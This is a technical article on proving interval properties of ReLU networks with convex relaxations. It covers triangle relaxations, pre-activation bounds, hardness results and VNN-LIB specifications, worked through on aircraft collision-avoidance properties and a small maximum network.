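# Verifying interval properties of neural networks by convex relaxation

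## Networks, output sets and the two properties

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a stated set. Testing cannot do this because there are infinitely many possible inputs, and a network that gives good outputs on a large sample may still give a bad one between the sampled points. Much of the work in the field concerns claims that the outputs stay within given limits for all inputs in the set. Convex relaxation can prove such claims by replacing the network's exact equations with looser constraints over which a computer can optimise quickly. If every output allowed by the looser constraints is within the limits, then the network's outputs are too.

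In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 networks that formed an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes sensor data about its own aircraft and an intruder, and scores the possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. The first property on their list covers a distant, slow intruder, at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Under those conditions, the score for "clear of conflict" should never exceed 1500.

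### Layers, input regions and reachable sets

A *feedforward* network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by its weight matrix W, its bias vector b and its activation function. The layer multiplies the incoming list by W, adds b, and applies the activation function to the result. The most common activation function in this literature is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). For a network with n layers, input x and output y, the whole computation is

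z₀ = x  
aₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ, for every layer k = 1, …, n  
zₖ = max(0, aₖ), for the hidden layers k = 1, …, n − 1  
y = aₙ

Each entry of aₖ is one *neuron*'s *pre-activation*, the number that enters the ReLU. A neuron is active when its pre-activation is positive and inactive when it is negative. Training has fixed the weights and biases, so the network is a function f from inputs to outputs.

Bollig gives an example with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The pre-activations are x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂, and the output adds the first two ReLU values and subtracts the third. Since ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) is x₂, the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of x₁ and x₂. Bollig then changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13, and the function is no longer clear. Trained networks resemble this second example but have many more neurons.

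The *input region* is the set of inputs that a claim covers. It is often a small neighbourhood of one chosen input, usually measured by ℓ∞ distance, the largest change in any single coordinate. For example, if a photograph has brightness values between 0 and 1, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around it contains every picture that differs from it by at most 0.1 at each pixel. This ball is a box, so linear inequalities describe it exactly.

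The *reachable set* is the exact set of outputs the network gives on the input region, { f(x) : x in the region }. For Bollig's maximum network on the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin, where both inputs run from −1 to 1, the reachable set is the interval from −1 to 1.

### Containment and equality

A set is *convex* if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Discs, boxes and half-spaces (the set of points on one side of a flat boundary) are convex, but a crescent is not. The *convex hull* of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For example, the hull of three points is the filled triangle with those corners.

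A reachable set need not be convex, even for a tiny network. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two outputs, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). At least one output is always zero, so the reachable set is an L made of two segments, one from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Its convex hull is the filled triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define two properties that differ on this point. Both concern a network, an input region and a set Y of outputs.

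An *interval property* is the claim that a convex set Y contains the whole reachable set. The name comes from methods that compute an interval for each output, and the most common choice of Y is a box of lower and upper bounds. The whole output space always contains the reachable set, so tighter sets are more informative. The tightest convex set is the convex hull of the reachable set. The aircraft claim is an interval property, with the half-space "score at most 1500" as Y. The standard robustness claim for a classifier, that every input in a small ball receives the same label l, is also an interval property. Its Y is the set of outputs in which label l scores at least as high as every other label, which is an intersection of half-spaces.

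*Output reachability* is the question of whether the reachable set equals Y. The two sets are equal when every input in the region gives an output in Y and every output in Y comes from some input in the region.

In the L-shaped example, let Y be the filled triangle. The interval property holds because the L lies inside the triangle, but the answer to output reachability is no because no input gives the output (½, ½). The two properties also differ in how they are refuted. A single input whose output falls outside Y, called a *witness*, refutes an interval property. Refuting the second half of equality, that every output in Y occurs, requires naming an output in Y and showing that no input produces it. The properties also differ in logical form. Bollig writes "every output occurs" with two alternating quantifiers, for all y there exists an x with f(x) = y, whereas containment needs only "for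 all x".

### Relaxations, soundness and completeness

A *linear programme* (LP) is the problem of minimising or maximising a linear function under linear constraints. One example is to maximise x₁ + x₂ with both variables between 0 and 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ at most 2. The maximum is 1.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = ½. Some algorithms solve every LP in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

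A *relaxation* of a hard optimisation problem is an easier problem that allows every solution the original allows and possibly more. For example, the largest whole number x with 2x at most 5 is 2, but if x can be any real number, the maximum is 2.5. The relaxed maximum is always an upper bound on the true maximum, because every solution to the original problem is still allowed.

A *convex relaxation* of a network applies the same idea to the network's equations. Its convex constraints allow every true behaviour of the network and some false ones. The outputs they allow form an *outer set*, which always contains the reachable set. A crude relaxation of the maximum network uses only the range of each of the three hidden neurons, without accounting for their shared inputs. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the ReLU values lie between 0 and 2, 0 and 1, and 0 and 1. Adding the first two and subtracting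 the third gives an outer set from −1 to 3, while the reachable set runs from −1 to 1.

This calculation illustrates soundness and completeness, the two standards by which the field judges a verifier. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines a method as *sound* if a property holds whenever the method returns "holds", and as *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and never returns "violated" for a true property. The crude relaxation is sound. It proves the true claim that the output is at most 4, and it could never prove the false claim that the output is at most 0.5. It is incomplete because it cannot prove that the output is at most 2, which is also true. A tool that returned "violated" whenever the outer set extended beyond Y would be wrong in this last case, where the relaxation supports only "unknown".

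Huang and colleagues sort verification methods by the property each can handle. They write that the convex optimisation method Wong and Kolter published in 2018 "works with interval property, but not reachability property". Their comparison table shows the same limitation, and it lists methods that exactly solve the network's equations as handling both properties. The limitation follows from the definitions, since an outer set may include outputs that the network never gives, and these can't be distinguished from the real ones using the outer set alone. Better relaxations since 2018 have therefore not removed it.

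### What different authors mean by "reachability"

The terms above are not universal. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021), which presents a common front end for 13 verifiers, uses "reachability properties" for claims that inputs from one region must produce outputs within another. This is the same as containment, the interval property. The paper also describes a family of "reachability-based" methods and notes that the output set they compute is often larger than the true one. Similarly, control engineers usually use "reachability analysis" to mean computing a set that encloses all the states a system can enter. An outer enclosure is acceptable when the aim is to show that the system stays away from danger.

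The survey by Huang and colleagues has this problem too. It covers a method by Xiang and colleagues called output reachable set estimation, which computes a set that encloses the reachable set or checks that no output is unsafe. Huang and colleagues conclude that the task is "actually to compute the interval property". Yet they call finding the greatest or smallest value of one output coordinate a "reachability problem", and an upper bound on such a value is one of the simplest interval properties.

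A third meaning is common in complexity theory. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) define REACH as the problem of deciding whether at least one valid input leads to a valid output. An interval property fails exactly when some input in the region leads to an output outside Y, so checking containment means solving REACH with the outputs outside Y counted as valid. If Y is a box with m output coordinates, a verifier can split this into 2m separate questions, one for each face.

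| Question about the region and Y | Type | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Does every input give an output in Y? | containment | interval property (Huang and colleagues); reachability property (Shriver and colleagues) |
| Do the outputs fill Y exactly? | equality | output reachability (Huang and colleagues) |
| Does some input give an output in Y? | existence | REACH (Sälzer and Lange) |

A paper that reports "reachability" results may therefore have answered any of these questions. The most reliable way to tell which one is to look at what the method returns. An enclosing set can answer only the first question, and a single input can answer only the third.

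### Why exact answers are costly

Verification is difficult only because the ReLU bends at zero. Suppose a verifier has *pre-activation bounds* for a neuron, which are lower and upper limits on its ReLU's input over the region. If both limits are positive, the ReLU outputs its input unchanged, and if both are negative, it outputs zero, so the neuron is linear either way. A neuron whose limits lie on both sides of zero is *unstable*, and an exact method has to consider the two cases separately. Once a case is fixed for every unstable neuron, the network is a single linear function on one piece of the input region, which an LP can check.

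With n unstable neurons, the problem can split into up to 2ⁿ pieces, and Katz and colleagues report that solvers which split it this way do show this exponential growth in practice. Each of their aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs, which would give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ pieces if all were unstable. Their own algorithm, Reluplex, could handle networks of that size because it postpones the splitting and can often ignore many of the ReLUs.

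Most of the combinations may be impossible when the network has few inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, use the number of linear pieces that can actually occur. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, that number grows no faster than n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. For two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, this is on the order of 10,000, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable combinations. For an image with hundreds of pixels, the exponent makes the bound too large to be useful. They prove that no general algorithm does essentially better than checking the pieces one by one, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time.

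3-SAT is also the source of the basic hardness result. An instance is a list of clauses, each with three entries that are true-or-false variables or their negations. The question is whether some assignment of the variables makes at least one entry in every clause true. A ReLU network can encode this question. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 if none is. The sum of these values over m clauses equals m exactly when the assignment satisfies them all. A fast method for deciding whether the output m can occur would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. This makes the existence question *NP-hard*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Hardly anyone expects such an algorithm to exist.

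Katz and colleagues published this argument in 2017, but the proof had two gaps, which Sälzer and Lange found and repaired. Real inputs can take values between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra piece to rule those values out, but every input from 0 to 1 passed the original piece's test. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The original proof also claimed that solutions are quick to check, but it put no limit on how many digits a solution might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which case each neuron is in as the solution, which an LP can check in polynomial time. The same argument shows that the hardness comes from the number of ReLU neurons, since the problem takes only polynomial time if that number stays below a fixed limit.

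Sälzer and Lange show that deciding occurrence is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove the same for containment, for any input region that includes an open set, however small or simply shaped. They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether every possible output occurs, so exact answers about occurrence are in general no easier to get than exact answers about containment. Froese and colleagues (2025) show that even estimating a ReLU network's maximum to within any constant factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method, whether or not it uses convex relaxation, can guarantee bounds within a fixed multiple of the truth on every network.

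Exact methods exist nonetheless, and many of them use a general-purpose solver to split the cases. They usually encode the problem as a *mixed-integer linear programme* (MILP), an LP in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Sälzer and Lange describe a version that writes each neuron's pre-activation as its output minus a remainder, where both are non-negative. A switch variable, either 0 or 1, forces one of the two to be zero. When the neuron is active, the remainder is zero, so the output equals the pre-activation. When it is inactive, the output is zero, so the pre-activation is zero or negative. The encoding expresses this in linear inequalities by capping each number at a large constant when the switch allows it to be positive, and at zero otherwise.

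The constants must be at least as large as any value the neuron can produce on the input region, or the encoding would exclude values that the network can produce. Suitable constants are guaranteed to exist only if every input coordinate is bounded above and below. For the neuron x₁ − x₂ in the maximum network, with both inputs between −1 and 1, the constant 2 is enough.

With this encoding, maximising an output coordinate gives its exact maximum, which determines whether a proposed upper bound holds. Adding a constraint that the output equal a particular point determines whether that point is in the output set. However, solving MILPs is NP-hard, and Huang and colleagues judge the plain encoding inefficient and describe later work that speeds it up with heuristics and parallel search. If the switches can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an LP again. With the tightest valid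 constants, this LP constrains each unstable neuron by the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex set containing the graph of its ReLU.

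## Writing an interval property as an optimisation problem

A convex set Y with flat sides consists of the outputs y that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, a₁·y ≤ b₁ up to aₖ·y ≤ bₖ. Each aᵢ holds one weight per output coordinate, and aᵢ·y is the weighted sum. All the network's outputs satisfy the inequality aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ exactly when the largest of those sums is at most bᵢ. The interval property therefore holds exactly when

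max { aᵢ·f(x) : x in the input region } ≤ bᵢ, for every i = 1, …, k.

This turns a claim about a set into k maximisation problems, each with a single number as its answer. If any maximum exceeds its limit, the input that attains that maximum is a counterexample to the claim, and the verifier can skip the remaining problems.

### How many problems a property needs

Checking the aircraft claim that the "clear of conflict" score never exceeds 1500 takes one optimisation problem. The weight vector is 1 for that score and 0 for the other four, and b is 1500. Checking that m outputs lie within a box takes 2m problems, because for each output the verifier maximises yⱼ to check the upper limit and −yⱼ to check the lower one.

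Verifying that a classifier with K classes is robust takes K − 1 optimisation problems, one for each wrong class. Each problem concerns a *margin*, the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) minimises one margin at a time, which is the same as maximising its negative. If every minimum is positive, no input in the region can change the label. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses 200 images and a network with 200 classes, which makes 199 margins per image and 39,800 in total.

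The last layer of the network is linear, so a verifier can build the weights aᵢ into it. If the last layer computes y = Wz + b, the margin between classes l and j is (Wₗ − Wⱼ)z + (bₗ − bⱼ), where Wₗ and Wⱼ are rows of W. A single neuron that computes this margin can replace the output layer. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) states the general verification problem in this form, so that verifying any property means finding the minimum or maximum of one number.

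Bounding a margin directly is better than bounding the two scores and comparing them. Suppose one class scores x + 1 and another scores x, with x between 0 and 10. The margin is always 1, but the scores range from 1 to 11 and from 0 to 10. Because these intervals overlap, a box around the outputs is not enough to prove that the first class always wins. The box doesn't capture how the two scores rise and fall together.

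The limits can also depend on the input. The 2026 competition includes an aircraft-taxiing controller whose output must stay within a band around a linear model Ax + b. The benchmark adds a connection that carries x to the output layer. The difference between the controller's output and Ax is then a linear function of the enlarged network's outputs, so the usual reduction applies.

### The maximum network

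A small version of the maximum network from the previous section will serve as an example from here on. It computes

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 1.

This is again the larger of the two inputs. Liu and colleagues use the same identity to encode maximum operations with ReLUs. To fit the layered form, a second hidden neuron can carry x₂ forward unchanged, since ReLU(x₂) = x₂ when x₂ is not negative. Only the neuron with pre-activation x₁ − x₂, which ranges from −1 to 1, is unstable.

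The reachable set is exactly the interval [0, 1]. No output lies outside it, because the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. Every value t in the interval is an output, for example at the input (t, t).

To prove the interval property with Y = [0, 1], a verifier solves two maximisation problems. The maximum of f is 1, attained at (1, 0) among other points, and the maximum of −f is 0, attained at (0, 0). Both equal their limits, so the property holds with no margin. This is easy to see by hand, but a relaxation has to replace the ReLU with a looser constraint, and adding the ranges of the two terms gives an upper bound of 2 on f.

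### Why relaxation suits these problems

Convex relaxation suits interval properties because of the shape of Y, the direction of the bound and the form of the objective.

A convex Y contains the reachable set exactly when it contains the set's convex hull, because the hull is the smallest convex set containing the reachable set. The maximisation problems also have the same maxima over the hull as over the reachable set. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of reachable points, so a linear function's value there is a weighted average of its values at those points and cannot exceed the largest. In the L-shaped example from the previous section, filling in the triangle adds outputs the network cannot produce, but the maximum of y₁ + y₂ is still 1.

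Taking the convex hull of the output set therefore loses no precision. A practical relaxation loses precision because it usually gives a set larger than the hull. Salman and colleagues point out that even the "optimal" relaxation in their framework is optimal for each nonlinear constraint separately, not for the network as a whole.

A containment proof also needs only an upper bound on each maximum. Suppose the largest "clear of conflict" score on the input region were 1200. A bound of 1450 would prove the claim about 1500 as well as the exact value would, but a bound of 1600 would leave the question open. Relaxations never underestimate the maximum, so their errors cannot lead to a proof of a false claim.

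Wong and Kolter apply this one-sided guarantee to new inputs whose correct label is unknown. Their method tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every input in a small ball around the new one. The system accepts the input if the proof succeeds and flags it otherwise. It therefore flags every adversarial example, meaning a slightly altered input that the network labels differently from the original, as long as the alteration is no larger than the ball's radius. It also flags some harmless inputs. It can still accept an ordinary input that the network mislabels, because the proof concerns only whether the label changes.

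Finally, each objective is linear. When the constraints are convex, any local maximum of a linear function is also a global one, so a solver that finds a local maximum has solved the problem. Many other objectives lack this property. On the square where y₁ and y₂ both run from −1 to 2, the function y₁² + y₂² has a local maximum of 2 at (−1, −1), but its global maximum is 8 at (2, 2).

If the objective is linear and the input region is convex, a relaxation has to replace only the ReLU equations and can keep the linear equations of each layer as they are.

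If Y is a disc, it does not fit this scheme directly, because describing it takes infinitely many linear inequalities, one for each tangent line. A verifier can instead prove that the outputs lie in a polygon inside the disc. This is sound, but the proof may fail when some outputs fall between the polygon and the circle.

### Specifications sorted by shape

Many useful requirements describe a safe set that is not convex. The ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked on the aircraft networks are of several kinds. These networks score five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system gives the advisory with the *lowest* score.

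| Property | Requirement on the scores | Shape | Problems per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | safe half-space | 1 maximisation |
| 5, 9, 10 | one named advisory is lowest | safe polytope | 4 maximisations |
| 6 | "clear of conflict" is lowest | safe polytope, two input boxes | 8 maximisations |
| 2 | "clear of conflict" is not highest | forbidden polytope | 1 disjointness test |
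| 3, 4 | "clear of conflict" is not lowest | forbidden polytope | 1 disjointness test |
| 7 | neither strong turn is lowest | two forbidden polytopes | 2 disjointness tests |
| 8 | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" is lowest | three forbidden polytopes | 3 disjointness tests |

A *polytope* here is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces. Properties 1, 5, 6, 9 and 10 require containment in a polytope, so they are interval properties. Property 6 covers intruders on either side but not those ahead, so its input region is two separate boxes. A verifier can check each box in turn.

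#### Forbidden polytopes

Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing, so that advisory must not have the lowest score. The bad outputs form a polytope defined by four inequalities, each of which puts the "clear of conflict" score at or below one of the others. The remaining outputs are safe, but they do not form a convex set. For example, with three advisories and "clear of conflict" listed first, the scores (1, 0, 4) and (1, 4, 0) are both safe because another advisory has a lower score. Their midpoint, (1, 2, 2), is unsafe because "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

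To prove such a property, a verifier has to show that the outer set and the forbidden polytope have no point in common. If linear inequalities describe the outer set, one LP is enough:

maximise t  
subject to y in the outer set  
and yⱼ − y_COC ≥ t, for each of the other four advisories j

Here y_COC is the "clear of conflict" score. For any y, the largest possible t is the smallest of the four differences. If the maximum of t over the outer set is negative, then for every output in that set at least one advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict", and the property holds.

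By linear programming duality, if the maximum is negative, there are four non-negative weights, adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of the differences is negative everywhere in the outer set. A successful test therefore proves an interval property, because it shows that the reachable set lies in a half-space that avoids the forbidden polytope. If the convex hull of the reachable set meets the polytope, no such half-space exists and the test fails, even if the reachable set itself avoids the polytope.

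Katz and colleagues did not face this restriction, because Reluplex works with the exact network equations. They proved properties 3 and 4 on all 42 networks they tested. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks. They later judged these failures acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. They found a counterexample to property 8, and their check of property 7 timed out.

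#### At least one detection survives

Some properties require at least one of several conditions to hold. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with a small version of the object detector YOLOv2. The network divides an image into a 13 × 13 grid and proposes five bounding boxes per cell, 845 in all. The property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with confidence above a threshold.

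It is sufficient to show that the same box survives on the whole input region. This is an ordinary interval property, but it is stronger than necessary, since different boxes may detect the object in different versions of the image.

A more direct proof would show that the boxes cannot all fail at once. If confidence were the only condition, joint failure would be a single forbidden polytope in which every confidence is at or below the threshold. But each box must also have the correct class, so it can fail in more than one way. With two ways to fail per box, ten boxes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forbidden polytopes.

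Another approach is to move the logic into the network. "p or q is at least τ" means that max(p, q) is at least τ, and the maximum network computes max(p, q) with one extra ReLU. "p and q are both at least τ" means that min(p, q) is at least τ, and min(p, q) equals p − ReLU(p − q). Repeating these steps turns any combination of "and" and "or" into a single inequality on one output. Agate, a verifier in the 2026 competition, similarly merges the network and the specification into a single model. The drawback for a convex method is that it must relax the extra ReLUs as well.

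#### Comparing two inputs

Some properties compare the network's outputs on two different inputs. Monotonicity, for example, requires that a larger input never gives a smaller output, and database systems need this from networks that estimate how many records a query will return. Such a property can't be written as a constraint on a single output. The usual solution is to treat two copies of the network as one network with the combined input (x, x′). The condition x ≤ x′ is linear, so the input region stays convex, and the property becomes f(x) − f(x′) ≤ 0, which can again be checked with one maximisation over that region.

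Katz and colleagues used two copies of the network to state global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs to give similar outputs. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and the input region is no longer a small ball. They could prove global robustness only for small networks.

### Stating the counterexample

Competition files state these properties the other way round, by describing what a violation would look like. The standard language is VNN-LIB, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give it a formal definition. A query consists of assertions about a network's inputs and outputs. It is satisfiable if some input makes all of them true. A solver returns either such an input or the answer "unsatisfiable". For the maximum network with Y = [0, 1], the assertions are:

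```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (or (< Y[0] 0.0) (> Y[0] 1.0)))
```

The first four lines describe the input region, and the last describes an output outside Y. No input satisfies all five, so the answer is "unsatisfiable", which means the property holds, although newcomers often take it to mean that the property fails.

The convention suits satisfiability solvers, which search for a single input that meets all the conditions. A safe polytope is a list of conditions joined by "and", so the query for a violation joins their negations with "or". For robustness, the solver looks for an input on which class 1 wins, or class 2 wins, and so on through the wrong classes. A forbidden polytope appears in the file as a plain list of assertions. Liu and colleagues note that optimisation-based methods usually add the complement of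 the safe set as a constraint and need that complement to be convex. A forbidden polytope already meets this condition, but if a safe polytope has several faces, the verifier must split its complement into half-spaces and solve a separate problem for each.

The choice between strict and non-strict inequalities matters at the boundary. If the last assertion above used ">=" instead of ">", the input (1, 0) would satisfy the query and the answer would be "satisfiable", even though the original claim, that the output never exceeds 1, is true.

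### Why the width of an interval matters

A sufficiently large box contains any bounded reachable set. For example, the outputs of the maximum network lie between −1000 and 1000. Huang and colleagues therefore ask for a set as close to the reachable set as possible. When a tool computes the interval itself, the result is of little use without some measure of how tight the interval is.

Evaluating the network on a few inputs limits how loose an upper bound can be. For the maximum network, the input (1, 0) gives the output 1, so no valid upper bound can be lower than 1, and an upper bound of 2 is too high by at most 1. In larger networks, the largest output that a search finds may be well below the true maximum, so this limit may be much larger than the bound's actual error.

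When the requirement fixes Y in advance, its limits determine how tight the bound must be. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe joins a network that generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance to a network that estimates the distance from the image. The specification allows the estimates a range only slightly wider than that of the requested distances. A verifier that computed a range ten times as wide would have proved a true interval property of the network, but not the one specified.

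## Replacing the network's constraints by convex ones

Of the network's constraints, a verifier has to relax only the ReLU equations, z = max(0, ẑ), one for each hidden neuron. Here ẑ is the neuron's pre-activation, one entry of the list aₖ in the layer equations, and z is the output of its ReLU.

### The triangle relaxation

Each layer's equation ẑₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ is linear, so it enters the LP unchanged. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) notes that this loses no precision. Encoding a stable neuron, whose pre-activation bounds l and u do not lie on opposite sides of zero, loses none either, because its ReLU equation is already z = ẑ or z = 0.

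An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u. Between l and u, the graph of its ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The convex hull of these segments is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Each side of the triangle gives one inequality:

z ≥ 0  
z ≥ ẑ  
z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l)

The last inequality describes the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which rises by u over a distance of u − l. If l = −1 and u = 1, it becomes z ≤ ½ẑ + ½. At ẑ = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to ½. For general l and u, the largest overestimate is −ul/(u − l), and it occurs at the bend, ẑ = 0.

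For an output inequality with weights a, the whole relaxed problem is:

maximise a·y  
subject to x in the input region, z₀ = x and y = ẑₙ  
ẑₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ, for every layer k  
z = ẑ, for every hidden neuron with l ≥ 0  
z = 0, for every hidden neuron with u ≤ 0  
z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and (u − l)z ≤ u(ẑ − l), for every unstable neuron

The proof that this LP is sound takes two lines:

1. For any input x in the region, the network's own values of ẑ and z satisfy every constraint, because l ≤ ẑ ≤ u and the triangle contains the graph of the ReLU.
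2. These values are therefore a feasible point with objective a·f(x), so the maximum of the LP is at least a·f(x).

The proof requires l and u to be valid bounds, but not tight ones. Bounds that are too wide only loosen the result, but it can be wrong if they are too narrow. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, but the verifier uses l = −1 and u = ½. At ẑ = 1, the third inequality then limits z to at most ⅔, which excludes the true output of 1.

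Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced these constraints to speed up an exact verifier called Planet. Planet uses a satisfiability solver to search over which neurons are active and which are inactive. Before it branches, it solves an LP built from the triangles to check whether the neuron states fixed so far can occur together. If the LP has no solution, Planet can discard every assignment that includes those states.

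Ehlers tested the triangle constraints on 500 problems about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Two general-purpose solvers, Gurobi and Yices, were too slow to be practical on the plain encoding. Both became much faster once Ehlers added these constraints to their input, and Gurobi then beat Planet in most cases. Wong and Kolter used the same triangles without any search, taking the relaxation's bound as the final answer.

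### Finding the pre-activation bounds

The upper side of the triangle depends on l and u, so a verifier has to find them before it can set up the LP. With only u, it could use z ≤ u, and with only l, it could use z ≤ ẑ − l. With neither, no linear function of ẑ is a valid upper bound on z.

The bounds for the first hidden layer are easy to compute exactly, because each pre-activation there is a linear function of the input. On an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an input x̄, a neuron with weights w and bias b has a pre-activation between

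w·x̄ + b − ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) and w·x̄ + b + ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

These bounds fix the triangles of the first layer. To bound a neuron in the second layer, the verifier builds an LP from the input region and the first layer's constraints, then minimises and maximises the neuron's ẑ. This has the same form as the final verification problem, but on a shorter network whose output is that neuron. The resulting bounds fix the second layer's triangles, and the verifier repeats the process for each later layer. By the soundness proof above, valid bounds in the earlier layers give valid bounds in the next one.

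*Interval arithmetic* finds the bounds faster by letting each input to a layer vary over its own interval, independently of the others. The upper bound on a pre-activation is the bias plus each positive weight times its input's upper limit and each negative weight times its input's lower limit. The lower bound uses the opposite limits. The ReLU then maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the network, and Ehlers notes that this is considerably faster than one call to an LP solver.

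Interval arithmetic can give looser bounds than the LP because it ignores all relationships between neurons' values, including exact linear ones. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two stable neurons output x + 1 and x + 2. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second value from the first, so its pre-activation is always −1. The LP finds exactly −1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 0.

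Over several layers, such losses can make the bounds useless. Wong and Kolter compared the methods on a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs, for input changes of up to 0.05. The true outputs ranged from 1.81 to 1.85 and from −1.33 to −1.29. The outer set from the triangles matched these ranges closely. Interval-style bounds ran from −11.68 to 13.47 and from −16.36 to 11.48, more than 600 times too wide. A random network is only an illustration, and the triangles' advantage depends on the size of the input region. With input changes of up to 0.25, more neurons became unstable and the triangle-based set was much looser.

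Solving LPs for the inner bounds takes a lot of computation because every neuron needs two of them. The aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, need up to 600 LPs for each input region before the verifier can start on the property. The LPs within one layer are independent and can run in parallel, but they can't start until the previous layer's LPs are solved. Salman and colleagues built a scheduler to run them on a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total.

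Several compromises avoid part of this computation. Salman and colleagues also tested a version that solves only the final LP exactly and takes the inner bounds from a faster method. Wong and Kolter compute all their bounds from feasible solutions of the dual LP, which they can find without a solver. Ehlers starts with interval arithmetic and then tightens the bounds with LPs, repeating the process until the total change falls below 1.0 or, for large networks, the number of updates reaches a limit.

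Ehlers's LPs also include the constraints describing the counterexample that Planet searches for. This tightens the bounds further, since they have to cover only the behaviours that would violate the property. Such bounds can show that no violation exists, but they may not hold for the rest of the input region, so a tool must not report them as the neurons' ranges.

### The maximum network

The maximum network, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between 0 and 1, shows the difference between the two methods. Each term ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic adds the ranges and bounds the output between 0 and 2.

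With pre-activation bounds of −1 and 1, the triangle limits the ReLU's output z by z ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½. Adding x₂ to both sides gives

f ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5,

which is at most 1.5. The LP attains this value at x₁ = x₂ = 1 with z = ½, as Mao and colleagues also find. The lower bound is 0, because neither z nor x₂ can be negative. The triangle therefore gives the interval [0, 1.5], while the reachable set is [0, 1].

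The overestimate comes from the ReLU's bend at 0. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the pre-activation is 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. The triangle also allows the ReLU to output ½ there, which accounts for the entire overestimate. Tightening l and u cannot remove this error, because −1 and 1 are already the exact limits of the pre-activation. Some relaxations that treat several neurons jointly do remove it.

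A second maximum shows how a loose early bound affects later triangles. The largest of three inputs is x₃ + ReLU(f − x₃), where f is the output of the first maximum network. The true range of the new pre-activation f − x₃ is −1 to 1, but the upper bound the verifier computes for it depends on how it bounds f.

| Method | Range for f − x₃ | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic throughout | [−1, 2] | 3 |
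| Triangles with interval pre-activation bounds | [−1, 2] | 2 |
| Triangles with LP pre-activation bounds | [−1, 1.5] | 1.9 |
| Triangles with exact pre-activation bounds | [−1, 1] | 1.75 |
| True values | [−1, 1] | 1 |

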